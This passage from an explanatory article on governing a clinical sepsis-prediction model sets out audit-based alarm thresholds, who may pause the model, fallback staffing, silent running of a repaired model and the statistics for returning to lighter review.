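During a crisis, people have little time to work out these costs or argue about who is in charge, so the service should decide beforehand what evidence will lead to which response. The invented service could use its monthly audit of 200 outputs, in which 17 errors raise an alarm.

| Sign | Response | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| An unusual share of patients with alarms in any week | Check for data faults and audit a sample of alarms within days | The person responsible for monitoring |
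| 17 or more errors in the audit | Test the catch rate on recent cases, and review every output if reviewers catch enough errors | The head of the service |
| 49 or more errors, or 27 or more if the catch rate is about 30% | Use the fallback procedure | The clinical AI committee |
| Alarms that staff cannot answer safely, or a fault likely to cause serious harm | Pause the model at once | The senior clinician on duty |

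The figures of 49 and 27 correspond to the error rates at which the fallback becomes cheaper. They are rough guides because 49 errors in 200 cases could reflect a true rate from about 19% to 31%. Close to the break-even rate, though, choosing the wrong arrangement adds little cost because the two cost nearly the same.

The first sign in the table, the share of patients with an alert, could have given the 24 hospitals an earlier warning. If they had set a limit three standard deviations above its average for the eight weeks before the first COVID-19 case, the share would have passed that limit the week after the first case. The number of alerts that week was still slightly below its earlier average, and it didn't clearly pass its own limit until two weeks later. The combined figures are smoother than a single hospital's would be, so a hospital working alone might have had to wait longer. Such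 a warning should start an investigation rather than automatically stop the model.

Someone who is always available should have the power to pause a model. A committee that meets monthly can't protect patients from a model that fails over a weekend, and the EU rules on suspending risky systems are of little use if nobody on duty knows how to suspend one. Finlayson and colleagues also want staff who report a problem to hear that the committee has received the report and, where appropriate, acted on it. Staff who get no reply may stop reporting problems.

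The fallback needs people as well as a written procedure. In the invented service, the fallback takes 2,000 more hours a month than full review, or about 13 extra full-time staff at 150 hours each. The service could arrange to borrow trained people from other departments and test the arrangement for a day each year, which would also show whether people had lost skill at working without the model. If it can't find enough people, it could use a simpler rule for some cases. Before hospitals had models such as Epic's, they screened for sepsis with short lists of clinical signs. These rules are less accurate than Epic's updated model, but they could be useful if that model failed.

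### Returning to lighter review

Stopping a model should be easier than restarting it, because the evidence for restarting takes longer to collect. Michigan's hospital had resumed live alerts from its original sepsis model by the time it adopted the updated one in late 2024. The letter and the 24-hospital study don't describe what evidence the committee required before turning the original back on.

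A service can first run the repaired model silently, recording its outputs without showing them to staff or acting on them. Finlayson and colleagues suggest this for models moving to a new clinical setting, and a model repaired after a shift is in a similar position. Staff make decisions unaided, so the service can compare the model's error rate with theirs on the same cases. Because staff can't see the outputs, the model can't influence how they treat patients, although treatment may still prevent some of the outcomes it predicted.

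If a model was helping, running it silently takes that help away. Wong and colleagues wanted to test both versions of the sepsis model silently at the same time, but the hospitals depended on the alerts for patient care. The researchers therefore ran only the original silently, after the updated version had taken over the live alerts. A service could similarly keep a restricted or recalibrated model in use while testing a replacement.

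Silent running doesn't show how reviewers will respond to the repaired model. The next stage is therefore to show reviewers its outputs, have them review every case, and measure the catch rate and wrongful override rate again. If the model is now much better, the old rates may no longer apply.

Suppose the invented service wants to go back to reviewing only its 1,000 least confident outputs each month. It needs to know how often the model is wrong about the other 9,000, which nobody would then check. Over three months of full review, the service could audit 600 outputs from that group and return to selective review only if the model was wrong about 25 or fewer. With 25 errors, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the error rate is about 6.1%, just under the break-even rate of 6.3%. The model would almost certainly pass if its error rate in this group had returned to the original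 2.2%. At the post-shift rate of 10.7%, the audit would find about 64 errors on average, so the model would almost certainly fail.

The service should keep auditing the unreviewed outputs afterwards and calculate new alarm limits from the repaired model's results. If the repaired model is wrong 2% of the time and the old limits assume 4%, its error rate could double and the audit would be no more likely to raise an alarm than it was before the shift.
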